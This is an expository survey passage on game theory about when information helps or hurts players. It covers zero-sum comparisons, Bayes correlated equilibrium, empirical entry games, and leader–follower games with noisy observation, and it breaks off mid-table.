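Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found the exact condition under which one information structure is at least as good for a player as another in every zero-sum game, solving a problem that Olivier Gossner and Jean-François Mertens had posed. Ann does at least as well under structure U as under structure V in every such game if and only if we can make the two structures identical by adding random errors to her signal in U and to Bob's signal in V. This condition is sufficient because errors in her signal cannot help her and errors in his cannot hurt her. She therefore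 does at least as well under U as under the common structure, and at least as well under the common structure as under V.

By this test, the kicker's best case in any zero-sum game is to be the only one who knows the wind, and his worst is for only the goalkeeper to know. The test does not rank the other two cases, where both know or neither does, because their order depends on the game. The kicker does better here if both know, but he would do worse in a game where only the goalkeeper had a choice. Pęski's theorem covered games with finitely many signals and actions. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) extended it to a broad class of games with infinitely many.

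### How much can information matter?

Pęski's condition ranks information structures but does not measure how much they differ. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) defines the distance between two structures as the most that switching between them can change a player's equilibrium payoff, across all zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1. The paper shows how to calculate this distance by adding errors to the players' signals until the two structures are as similar as possible.

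With two equally likely states, the distance is at most 1, which it reaches between a structure where only Ann knows the state and one where only Bob does. Suppose both guess the state, and Ann gets 1 if only she is right, −1 if only Bob is right, and 0 otherwise. She gains one half on average when only she knows the state and loses one half on average when only Bob does.

Gensbittel and colleagues found that if Ann receives a further signal whose errors are unrelated to everything else the players observe, the most she could gain from her other signals falls or stays the same. They also found that if Bob learns more, the most Ann could gain from a signal of her own rises or stays the same, provided that her signals and what he already knew are independent given the state. Likewise, in the penalty kick, knowing the wind is worth more to the kicker when the goalkeeper knows it too.

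The difference between common knowledge and almost common knowledge mostly disappears in zero-sum games. Suppose that, with probability at least 99%, each player is at least 99% sure of the true state. Gensbittel and colleagues proved that the distance from common knowledge of the state is then at most 0.2. This distance shrinks to zero as the players become surer. The email game's information structure therefore approaches common knowledge as its messages become more reliable. The commanders' failure to attack depended on their wish to act together, which players in a zero-sum game do not have.

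High levels of belief can still affect payoffs in a zero-sum game. Gensbittel and colleagues constructed an infinite sequence of information structures, each giving both players one more signal than the last. Any two of these structures are at least some fixed distance apart, even though later ones share more and more levels of belief. In one-person decisions, by contrast, the effect of further signals eventually fades. They prove a minimum distance of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ but strongly suspect that the real figure is much larger.

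### Information that everyone receives

In games that aren't zero-sum, public information can make everyone worse off. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that this can happen when the information leaves people unable to insure each other.

Suppose Ann's farm will produce 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry one, while Bob's will do the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Both farmers dislike risk, which we can represent by making each one's payoff the square root of the number of sacks they end up with. Without a forecast, they agree to split the harvest equally, so each is sure of 50 sacks and a payoff of about 7.1.

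If a reliable forecast arrives before the farmers make this agreement, the one who is going to have corn no longer has any reason to share it. Before hearing the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, with an average payoff of 5, the same as from a certain 25 sacks. So each would give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks to stop the forecast.

The harm depends on timing, because the forecast makes no difference if the farmers have already agreed to share. Hirshleifer considered this the more realistic assumption, since people usually trade while news is arriving. Public information can also help people choose what to produce. If the forecast told the farmers which crop to plant, they would have to weigh a larger harvest against the loss of insurance.

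Hirshleifer also showed that information can be valuable to one person but worthless to the community. In his example, everyone will have 200 units of corn if state A occurs and 80 if state B occurs, and people can trade claims to corn in either state. Someone who secretly learns that A is coming can sell her claims to corn in B at the old price and end up with 333 units instead of 200. If she learns that B is coming, she can end up with 200 units instead of 80. But if everyone learns the state at the same time, claims to corn in the other state become worthless, and everyone is left with their original 200 or 80 units. People may therefore spend real resources to learn something that only redistributes corn.

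Public information can also hurt players by changing how they compete. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game by Bassan and colleagues in which nobody needs insurance. Ann guesses whether a card is red or black, and Bob hears her guess before making his own. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If their guesses differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither has seen the card, Bob guesses the opposite colour from Ann, and each earns an average of $3. If both have seen it, they both name the true colour and get $2 each. Ann would earn $6 by looking at the card in secret, since Bob would still contradict her. But if he knew she had looked, he would copy her guess, and each would get $2.

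### When everyone gains

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information can benefit everyone. In these games, some combination of payoffs that is possible with the better information is at least as good for every player as any other, so the players have no conflict over which outcome is best.

The best combination must be an equilibrium, because no player could get more by doing anything else. It is also at least as good for everyone as any equilibrium with coarser information, since players could ignore the extra detail and get the same payoffs. One-person decisions are a special case.

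Knowing more about the payoffs does not improve every equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose one of two restaurants, want to eat together, and both prefer the one with the better cook. Once they know which one that is, they can both go there. But if each expects the other to go to the worse restaurant, both going there is also an equilibrium.

Bassan and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a set of possible payoffs contains no combination that is best for everyone, there is some game with those payoffs in which more information hurts a player, meaning that she prefers one equilibrium with coarser information to every equilibrium with finer information. But there may be other games with the same possible payoffs in which nobody is harmed. In the greenhouse example, Ann and Bob would each like the other to do all the work, yet both gain when either of them learns the temperature.

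### When the better-informed player earns less

The greenhouse example shows that the better-informed player may do worse than the other. In *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) give an example in which the better-informed player does worse because of uncertainty about what the other player will do.

Ann and Bob each decide whether to invest in a project. The state is −1, 0.75 or 2, with equal probability. If both invest, each gets the state. A player who invests alone gets the state minus 1, and a player who doesn't invest gets 0. Ann knows the state. Bob sees only a signal, which is bad if the state is −1, good if it is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad if it is 0.75.

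We can find the only equilibrium by ruling out bad choices one at a time:

1. Ann invests if the state is 2 and does not invest if it is −1, whatever Bob does.
2. After a bad signal, Bob thinks the state is −1 with probability 2/3. Investing would earn him at most 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 0.75, or about −1.08, so he does not invest.
3. After a good signal, he thinks the state is 2 with probability 2/3. Investing earns him at least 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−0.25) = 1.25, so he invests.
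4. If the state is 0.75, Ann expects Bob to invest half the time. Investing earns her an average of 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/2 × (−0.25) = 0.25, so she invests.

| State | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's signal | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Who invests | Nobody | Ann only | Both | Both |
| Ann's payoff | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Bob's payoff | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |

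In the middle state, Ann earns 0.25 on average and Bob earns 0.375. In the other two states, they earn the same amount as each other. Ann sometimes invests alone, but Bob never does, because whenever he sees a good signal he knows Ann is investing.

Ann's information about the state is perfect, but it is not a refinement of Bob's, because she does not see his signal. If she saw it, she would still invest with him in the middle state when it was good, and each would get 0.75. When it was bad, she would know he would not invest, so she would stay out too and get 0 instead of −0.25. Bob's choices would not change, since steps 2 and 3 do not depend on what Ann does in the middle state. The gap would close because both would earn an average of 0.375 in that state.

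Awaya and Krishna stress that their result compares the two players and does not show that knowing the state hurts Ann. Knowing it helps her. If she had only a signal like Bob's, with independent errors, each player would invest only after a good signal and would earn an average of 0.125 in the middle state. Learning the state raises Ann's average to 0.25 and Bob's to 0.375, so he gains twice as much from her knowledge as she does.

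The example does not depend on having only three states. Awaya and Krishna proved a similar result for a normally distributed state, with a signal for Bob that is more likely to be good when the state is higher. Bob earns more than Ann if the signal switches from mostly bad to mostly good at a point between 0.5 and 1, the switch is sharp enough, and the possible states are spread out enough.

If the signal switches below 0.5, a sharp enough switch gives Ann the higher payoff. In the three-state game, if the middle state is 0.25 instead of 0.75, investing there would earn Ann an average of −0.25, so she stays out. Bob still invests after a good signal, because the state is probably 2. If the state is actually 0.25, he has invested alone and loses 0.75. He therefore loses an average of 0.375 in the middle state, while Ann loses nothing.

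## What can be predicted without knowing who knows what?

An economist studying a market can usually see what the firms did, but not what their managers knew when they chose. This makes prediction difficult, because the same payoffs can lead to different equilibria under different information. One approach is to work out everything that could happen under any information the managers might have had.

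### Outcomes that fit some information structure

To make predictions without knowing exactly what the players know, Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, split a game into two parts. The basic game consists of the players, their actions and payoffs, and the prior probabilities of the states. The information structure describes the players' signals. An analyst specifies the whole basic game but only a minimum information structure, which contains the signals that the players certainly receive. The players may also receive signals that the analyst knows nothing about.

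An outcome is a joint probability distribution over the states, the minimum signals and the players' actions. To test whether an outcome is possible, imagine a mediator who knows the state and everyone's signals. She draws a combination of actions with the probabilities that the outcome specifies, and privately recommends to each player her part of it. The outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player can ever gain by disobeying. With two players, this means that for every signal t₁, every recommended action a₁ and every alternative a₁′,

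$$\sum_{a_2,\,t_2,\,\theta}\nu(a_1,a_2,t_1,t_2,\theta)\,\big[u_1(a_1,a_2,\theta)-u_1(a_1',a_2,\theta)\big]\ge 0$$

and the same holds with the players' roles reversed. Here ν is the probability of each combination of actions, signals and state. The sum compares obeying with disobeying, averaged over everything player 1 does not know. These inequalities are called obedience constraints.

Bergemann and Morris proved that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can occur in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when the players have at least the minimum information and perhaps more. Oyama (2023), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, gives a short proof for the case where the minimum is no information at all:

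1. Take an equilibrium under any information structure. Several signals may lead a player to the same action. That action is a best response after each of them, so it is also a best response for someone who knows only that one of them occurred. A player who received the action as a recommendation would therefore obey.
2. Take any outcome that satisfies the obedience constraints, and let the mediator's recommendations be the players' signals. Following them is then an equilibrium.

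With the theorem, the analyst does not have to search through every possible information structure. The constraints are also linear in the probabilities ν, so linear programming can find the highest or lowest value of, say, total investment.

The mediator is usually imaginary, but Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in *Information Design* that the same mathematics applies to a real one, such as a regulator who chooses how much a bank's stress test will disclose. The regulator may not know what depositors have already heard. If she has to rely on what they tell her, she can bring about fewer outcomes, because they must also have a reason to tell the truth.

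### A game with two actions and two states

Suppose a market is equally likely to be good or bad. A firm that invests earns $0.5 million in a good market and loses $1 million in a bad one, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Let p_G and p_B be the probabilities that the firm invests in a good and in a bad market. If the analyst assumes no minimum information for the firm, a recommendation to invest is worth obeying when 0.5 × p_G is at least p_B. Whenever this condition holds, a recommendation to stay out is also worth obeying.

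The firm might therefore invest as much as 75% of the time, although it would never invest without information. It reaches this maximum if its managers see a report that is favourable in every good market and in half of the bad ones. A favourable report then raises the probability of a good market to 2/3, at which the firm just breaks even by investing.

Now suppose we know that the managers have their own signal, which is right with probability q in either kind of market. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, derive a formula for this case. With these payoffs, their formula implies that p_B can be at most 0.5 × p_G if q is 2/3 or less, and at most 0.5 × p_G + 1 − 1.5q if q is higher.

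| Accuracy of the firm's own signal | Lowest possible p_G | Highest possible p_B | Overall probability of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 50% | 0 to 75% |
| 60% | 0 | 50% | 0 to 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 30% | 20% to 65% |
| 90% | 70% | 15% | 35% to 57.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |

A signal that is right 60% of the time leaves the range unchanged, because the firm would never invest based on that signal alone. Once the signal is right more than 2/3 of the time, each improvement in it narrows the range. Further information can still change the managers' minds, but it has to outweigh what they already know.

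With two firms, each also cares what the other does. Suppose neither certainly knows anything, and investing together changes each firm's profit by $0.1 million, either up or down. The most that the firms can invest in total is then:

| Effect of investing together | Both invest in a bad market | Only one does | Neither does | Each firm's overall probability of investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of $0.1 million | 67% | 0 | 33% | 83% |
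| Loss of $0.1 million | 0 | 80% | 20% | 70% |

Both firms always invest in a good market, whether they gain or lose from investing together. If they gain, a single public report produces the most investment, because a firm that invests by mistake does so alongside the other. If they lose, the most investment requires separate private reports that never mislead both firms at once.

### When more information leaves fewer possibilities

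The narrowing range in the one-firm example reflects a general result. In every one-player decision problem, a signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria or leaves it unchanged. Bergemann and Morris found the corresponding ordering of information for games with many players and called it individual sufficiency.

To compare two information structures, S and S′, imagine that each player receives a signal from both. There are many ways to do this, since the signals in S and S′ can be correlated in different ways. S is individually sufficient for S′ if, in at least one of these arrangements, a player who has seen her signal from S would learn nothing from her S′ signal about the state or about the other players' S signals. Bergemann and Morris proved that this condition holds exactly when S allows no outcomes that S′ rules out, whatever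 the basic game. (Outcomes here cover only states and actions, because the signals differ.)

Giving every player additional signals always produces a structure that is individually sufficient for the original. But the order depends on what each player knows, which can differ greatly from what the players know collectively. Suppose a market is good exactly when the two coins in the earlier example match, and Ann and Bob see one coin each. The two coins together reveal the state, but neither player learns anything about it from one coin, and both know this. This structure and one in which nobody sees a coin are individually sufficient for each other, so they allow the same Bayes correlated equilibria.

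More information leaves fewer possible outcomes under Bayes correlated equilibrium, even though a better-informed player can do everything she could do before and more. Bergemann and Morris explain that information has two effects. It lets players adapt their actions to more circumstances, which makes new outcomes feasible. It also gives them more opportunities to deviate profitably, which stops some old outcomes from being equilibria. Bayes correlated equilibrium already allows for any extra information the players might have, so only the effect on deviations remains.

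This second effect is how information can hurt the player who receives it. In Osborne's example, learning the state openly cut Ann's payoff from 2 to 0.3. If an analyst assumes no minimum information, her average payoff can be anything from 0.2 to 2.5, and it is highest when she learns the state half the time and Bob cannot tell whether she has. If the analyst assumes she knows the state, her payoff can only be 0.3. This assumption shrinks the set of possible outcomes, as the theorem requires, and the outcomes it removes include the best ones for Ann, though in another game it might remove the bad ones instead.

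### Estimating how much rivals hurt each other

Economists use these results to estimate payoffs from data on what firms did. A standard application is a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2023) compares four information structures for this game, called complete, private, one-sided and null.

We can compare them using a simple version of the game from Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*. Each firm's profit as the only entrant is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the other's. Entry by the rival lowers it by 0.5. If the firms do not randomise, the equilibrium probabilities are:

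| Information structure | What the firms know | Neither enters | One enters | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both firms' profitability | 25% | 68.75% | 6.25% |
| Private | Each knows only its own | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| One-sided | Firm 1 knows its own, firm 2 knows nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Null | Neither knows anything | Undetermined | Undetermined | 0 |

With complete information, both firms enter only if each can make a profit despite the other. With private information, a firm enters if its profitability is above 0.2, because its rival enters 40% of the time and this lowers the firm's profit by 0.2 on average. Some firms therefore enter and lose money. In the one-sided case, firm 2 would only break even on average as the sole entrant, so it stays out because firm 1 might enter. In the null case, a lone entrant breaks even on average, so at most one firm enters.

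Each structure in the table gives the firms at least as much information as the one below it, so the sets of Bayes correlated equilibria are nested, with the smallest at the top. The Nash equilibria are not ordered this way, since the probability that both firms enter rises from 0 to 16% and then falls to 6.25%.

A wrong assumption about information can badly distort an estimate. Suppose the firms have private information and both enter 16% of the time, but an economist assumes complete information. She would conclude that a rival's entry costs a firm only 0.2, because that cost would make both firms enter 16% of the time under complete information. If the firms instead had complete information and she assumed it was private, she would see both enter 6.25% of the time and estimate the cost at 2. In this simple game she could notice her error by checking how often neither firm enters, but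 richer models may fit the data and still be wrong.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni avoid this risk by assuming only that firms know at least their own profitability. They keep every value of the payoffs for which some Bayes correlated equilibrium matches the data, which usually gives a range rather than a single estimate. They applied the method to supermarkets in 484 local markets in northern and central Italy to test whether large shopping malls keep local competitors away. For markets with a mall and no other supermarket, a model with complete information predicted that removing the mall would substantially raise the probability of at least two supermarket groups operating there. Under the weaker assumption, removing the mall could raise or lower that probability.

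Koh studied McDonald's and Burger King in about 55,000 urban neighbourhoods in the United States. Both chains were present in 5% of them, only McDonald's in 15%, only Burger King in 6% and neither in 74%. Restaurants rarely open or close, so Koh used a stricter concept, Bayes stable equilibrium, which also requires that neither firm wants to change its decision after seeing the other's. The table shows 95% confidence ranges for the effect of a rival's presence on profit, measured in standard deviations of the part of profit that Koh could not observe:

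| Minimum information assumed | Effect on McDonald's | Effect on Burger King |
|---|---|---|
| Null | −1.83 to 1.62 | −1.81 to 1.22 |
| One-sided: McDonald's knows its own profitability | −0.89 to −0.14 | −1.19 to −0.25 |
| Private: each knows its own | No value fits | No value fits |

With no assumption about information, the data do not even show whether the chains hurt each other. Assuming that both know their own profitability seems too strong, because no payoffs in the model then fit the data, although another part of the model, such as the form of the profit function, could be at fault. The one-sided assumption gives useful estimates, and it is plausible, since other restaurants have opened beside a McDonald's to benefit from its market research. With the stricter equilibrium concept, Koh's ranges jointly cover at most 5% of the volume that Bayes correlated equilibrium would allow under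 the same information assumptions.

### Comparing outside providers of information

An analyst who knows what private information the players have may still want to compare outsiders, such as forecasters or rating agencies, who could tell the players more. In *Comparison of Oracles*, Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) study information providers who make public announcements based on what they know. One provider dominates another if, in every game and for every announcement rule the other could use, she has a rule that leads to the same set of equilibrium outcomes. A rule that leads to a larger set does not count, because a provider cannot choose which equilibrium the players reach, and the additional ones might be worse.

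In their example, two banks must each borrow today or tomorrow. Conditions will be bad on one of the two days, and the wider economy is in one of two situations, so there are four equally likely states. Conditions are bad today in states T1 and T2, and tomorrow in M1 and M2. One provider is an analyst who reads the central bank's statements closely, and the other is a firm that surveys the market.

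| True state | T1 | T2 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States bank 1 cannot rule out | T1, M2 | T2, M1 | T2, M1 | T1, M2 |
| States bank 2 cannot rule out | T1 | T2, M2 | M1 | T2, M2 |
| States the analyst cannot rule out | T1, M1 | T2 | T1, M1 | M2 |
| States the survey firm cannot rule out | T1, T2 | T1, T2 | M1, M2 | M1, M2 |

If both banks borrow on the good day, each earns $10 million. If only one does, it earns $25 million and the other loses $1 million. If both choose the bad day, each loses $5 million.

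The survey firm can say nothing or announce which day is bad. If it announces the bad day, both banks choose the good day and earn $10 million. The analyst can achieve the same result by announcing all she knows. She cannot tell T1 from M1, but both banks can. She can also announce only whether the economy is in situation 1 or 2. Bank 1 then always knows which day is bad, but bank 2 still cannot tell T2 from M2. In those two states, there is an equilibrium in which bank 2 picks a day at random, bank 1 earns an average of $17.5 million, and bank 2 earns $4.5 million.

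The analyst therefore dominates the survey firm if announcements cannot be random, although her partition does not refine the firm's. Random announcements remove her advantage. Suppose the survey firm names the bad day correctly three times in four. A bank that is unsure of the day becomes 75% confident when the firm says "today". To give bank 1 the same beliefs, the analyst's announcement must be three times as likely in T1 as in M2, and in T2 as in M1. It must also be equally likely in T1 and M1, because she cannot tell them apart. It is then nine times as likely in T2 as in M2, so bank 2 becomes 90% confident instead of 75%.

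Lagziel and colleagues prove that, when random announcements are possible and the players' finest common coarsening has only one cell, as it does here, one provider dominates another exactly when her partition refines the other's. Neither the analyst's partition nor the survey firm's refines the other, so neither provider dominates. With several cells, it is enough for a provider to refine the other's partition within each cell, unless her own partition creates an "information loop", a closed path that passes from one cell to another through states she cannot distinguish. She must use the same announcement probabilities in such states, so what she says in one cell limits what she can say in the others. Lagziel and colleagues fully characterise dominance with loops for two cells, but for three or more they give only necessary conditions.

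## What is it worth to see the other player's action?

A player who sees her opponent's action before choosing her own can make her choice depend on it. If he does not know that she will see it, this cannot hurt her on average, for the same reason that secretly learning about the payoffs cannot. If he does know, he may choose a different action, and she can end up better or worse off than if she had chosen without seeing his action.

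### Who moves first in a zero-sum game

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, reissued in 2007), studied zero-sum games by comparing each one with two auxiliary games. In one, Ann moves first and Bob knows her choice when he makes his. In the other, Bob moves first and Ann knows his choice. Let π(a, b) be Ann's payoff when she chooses a and he chooses b, and let v be her equilibrium payoff when neither sees the other's choice. Then

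$$\max_a\min_b \pi(a,b)\;\le\; v\;\le\;\min_b\max_a \pi(a,b)$$

The left side is what Ann gets if Bob sees her choice, the middle is what she gets if neither sees the other's, and the right side is what she gets if she sees his. In matching pennies, the three numbers are −$1, $0 and $1, so Ann gains $1 by seeing Bob's coin and loses $1 if he sees hers. If the original game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, all three numbers are equal and seeing the other player's action is worth nothing.

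Seeing an action is different from knowing how the other player will choose it. If Bob knows only that Ann will toss her coin, he still wins just half the time. *The minimax property in infinite two person win lose games* (Holzman, 2024) explains von Neumann's minimax theorem in these terms. In a finite zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by announcing the probability of each of her actions, as long as her opponent does not see which one she takes.

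Outside zero-sum games, such an announcement can benefit the player who makes it. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a player who can commit to probabilities generally does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose a train ticket costs $3 and an inspection costs the company $1. A passenger caught without a ticket pays $10, of which the company keeps $3.

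| What passengers know | Company's inspection rate | Passengers who buy tickets | Company's income per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the rate nor whether an inspector is coming | 30% | 2/3 | $2 |
| Whether an inspector is coming | 100% | All | $2 |
| Only the rate, to which the company has committed | Just over 30% | All | About $2.70 |

The company gains by letting passengers know the rate and hiding where the inspectors are.

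### Leaders and followers

Suppose both firms in the duopoly have a unit cost of 3 and everyone knows this. The price is still 12 minus total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 3 and earns 9.

Now suppose firm 2's managers see firm 1's output before choosing their own, and firm 1's managers know this. Firm 2's best reply to q₁ is (9 − q₁)/2, which leaves firm 1 with a margin of (9 − q₁)/2 on each unit. Firm 1's profit is therefore q₁ × (9 − q₁)/2, which is highest when q₁ = 4.5. Firm 2 then produces 2.25. Firm 1 earns 10.125 and firm 2 earns 5.0625.

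Economists call firm 1 the leader, firm 2 the follower and this result the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed it in 1934. Bertschinger, Jost and colleagues cite games of this kind as examples of information that hurts the player who receives it. Firm 2 loses 3.9375 because firm 1's managers know that firm 2's managers will look. If firm 2's managers looked in secret, they would see an output of 3, produce 3, and earn 9 as before.

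The follower does better if the firms compete on price. Suppose production costs nothing, and each firm sells 4 units plus its rival's price minus its own. At prices of 5 and 6, the cheaper firm sells 5 units and the other sells 3.

| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's price | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 2 sees firm 1's price first | 6 | 5 | 18 | 25 |

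Firm 1 raises its price because it knows firm 2 will respond by raising its own. Both firms gain, but firm 2 gains more because it can undercut firm 1.

Whether being seen helps the leader depends on whether she needs to be unpredictable. Suppose the simultaneous game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and the follower has only one best reply to each action. The leader can then choose her equilibrium action and get the same reply, so being seen cannot leave her worse off than in that equilibrium. She gains if another action would draw a reply that leaves her better off. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, and the leader loses because the follower can exploit any action he sees.

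The effect on the follower depends on how the leader changes its action. Firm 2 sells at a lower price when firm 1 raises its output, but gains customers when firm 1 raises its price. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, found that in a broad class of duopolies between identical firms, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if the firms moved simultaneously.

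### When the follower's view is slightly unreliable

A follower may see the leader's action only imperfectly, and market makers, for example, may see only the total of all orders. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a tiny chance of error eliminates the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with a simplified duopoly, in which the payoffs in German marks were:

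| | Follower produces a small amount | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a large amount | Leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | Leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| Leader produces the normal amount | Leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | Leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

If the follower cannot see the leader's choice, the leader does better by producing the normal amount, whatever the follower does. Both players produce that amount, and the leader earns 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader can produce the large amount and earn 4.80, because the follower's best reply is to produce the small amount.

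Now suppose the follower's signal of the leader's choice is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower were certain that the leader would produce the large amount, he would dismiss a "normal" signal as an error and produce the small amount. The leader could then switch to the normal amount and earn 6.40. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader always produces the large amount. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to produce the normal amount, as if the follower saw nothing.

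Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In one of these, the leader produces the large amount 99% of the time and the normal amount 1% of the time, which is also how often the signal is wrong. A "normal" signal is therefore equally likely to be true or false. After seeing one, the follower is indifferent and produces the small amount 49% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent too. She earns about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, she still earns 4.60 in the corresponding equilibrium.

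The leader keeps most of her advantage in this equilibrium because she sometimes produces the normal amount, which gives the follower a reason to respond to the signal. In a third equilibrium, she almost always produces the normal amount. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore needed a separate theory of how players choose between equilibria, and theirs selects the one that favours the leader.

Huck and Müller had students at Humboldt University in Berlin play the game for several rounds, with a new partner each time. The number of leaders who chose the large amount was:

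| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction fits the first-round choices with 10% noise fairly well, but not the later ones. Across all the noisy games, followers who received a "large" signal produced the normal amount in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly treated the signal as true, and leaders learned to rely on this. The experiment is weaker evidence that followers randomised as van Damme and Hurkens predict, because few followers received a "normal" signal once most leaders were choosing the large amount.

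The reply based on randomising does not work in every setting. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to several leaders and followers. They found that in almost all such games, players can still approximately reach at least one outcome of perfect observation when observation is slightly noisy. But Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, studied leaders who must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. No randomised equilibrium in that setting comes close to the perfect-observation outcome when observation is slightly noisy.

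A small cost of looking can also eliminate the leader's advantage. In the original duopoly, if firm 2's managers were sure that firm 1 had produced 4.5, they would not pay to check. Firm 1 would then prefer to produce 3.375, earning about 11.4 against firm 2's output of 2.25. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games even a small cost makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not see the leader's action. If players sometimes make mistakes, the follower has a reason to look, and the advantage returns.

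### Uncertainty about who sees what

In Bagwell's game, both players know exactly how reliable the signal is. Real firms may be unsure whether a rival has seen their plans, or whether the rival thinks that they have seen its own. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, studied such doubts in two-player games whose payoffs are common knowledge. Their model has three states, which differ only in who sees whose action:

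| State | 0: nobody sees | 1: Bob sees Ann's action | 2: Ann sees Bob's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| States Ann cannot rule out | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| States Bob cannot rule out | 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 2 |

Each player knows whether she will see the other's action. If she will not, she may be unsure whether the other will see hers.

The main example in the paper is a coordination game with three actions for each player. Suppose Ann and Bob each go to an Italian restaurant, a Thai restaurant or a canteen, and get nothing unless they meet:

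| | Bob: Italian | Bob: Thai | Bob: canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: Italian | Ann 4, Bob 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Thai | 0, 0 | Ann 2, Bob 4 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: canteen | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |

Meeting at any of the three places is an equilibrium. If it is common knowledge that neither player sees the other's choice, all three places are rationalizable for both, because each is the best choice for a player who expects the other to go there.

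Now suppose everyone knows that Ann chooses first, so only state 0 or state 1 is possible. In fact Bob will not see her choice, and both of them know this. Ann can still get her preferred outcome because of what they believe at higher levels:

1. If Ann thought it was commonly believed that Bob would see her choice, she would go to the Italian restaurant, because he would follow her.
2. Suppose Bob cannot see her choice but thinks that she has the beliefs in step 1. He expects her to go to the Italian restaurant, so he goes there too.
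3. Suppose Ann knows that he cannot see her choice but thinks that he has the beliefs in step 2. She expects him at the Italian restaurant and goes there.
4. Suppose Bob thinks that she has the beliefs in step 3. He goes there as well, and so on.

We can extend the chain to give Ann and Bob any finite number of levels of mutual belief that Bob cannot see Ann's choice, and the Italian restaurant remains the only rationalizable choice for both. As in the email game, a belief far up the hierarchy determines what the players do, even if each knows the true state.

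The same chain has a different result in the duopoly with costs of 3. If firm 1's managers think it is commonly believed that firm 2 will see their output, they produce 4.5. If firm 2's managers see nothing but think that firm 1's managers believe this, they produce 2.25. In the next three steps, firm 1 produces 3.375, firm 2 about 2.81, and firm 1 about 3.09. The outputs approach 3, which is what each firm produces when it is common knowledge that neither sees the other's choice. The leader's advantage fades because the Stackelberg outcome is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the restaurant game, meeting at the Italian restaurant is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so every step of the chain leads the players there.

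### Which outcomes survive

Penta and Zuazo-Garin proved that the restaurant example is typical of games with finitely many actions in which the leader's preferred outcome is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They also assume that best replies are unique and that the leader is never indifferent between two actions once she accounts for the follower's reply. In these games, if everyone knows that Ann cannot see Bob's action, but there may be doubts about whether he sees hers, she gets her preferred outcome for almost all belief hierarchies.

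"Almost all" means the same here as "typical" in Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem. There are exceptions, such as common knowledge that Bob sees nothing, but hierarchies that give Ann her preferred outcome lie arbitrarily close to each one. Neither theorem measures how common the exceptions are among real people.

If either player might see the other's action, a chain can also start from state 2, in which Bob chooses first and gets his preferred outcome. For almost all hierarchies, a player who does not see the other's choice then has only one rationalizable action, either the Italian or the Thai restaurant. No chain starts from the canteen or leads to it, so doubts about observation almost always rule it out.

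This does not guarantee that Ann and Bob will meet. Suppose neither sees the other's choice, but each thinks there is some chance that the other will see theirs. If the size of this chance is common knowledge, the rationalizable choices are:

| Chance that each player gives to being seen | Ann's choices | Bob's choices |
|---|---|---|
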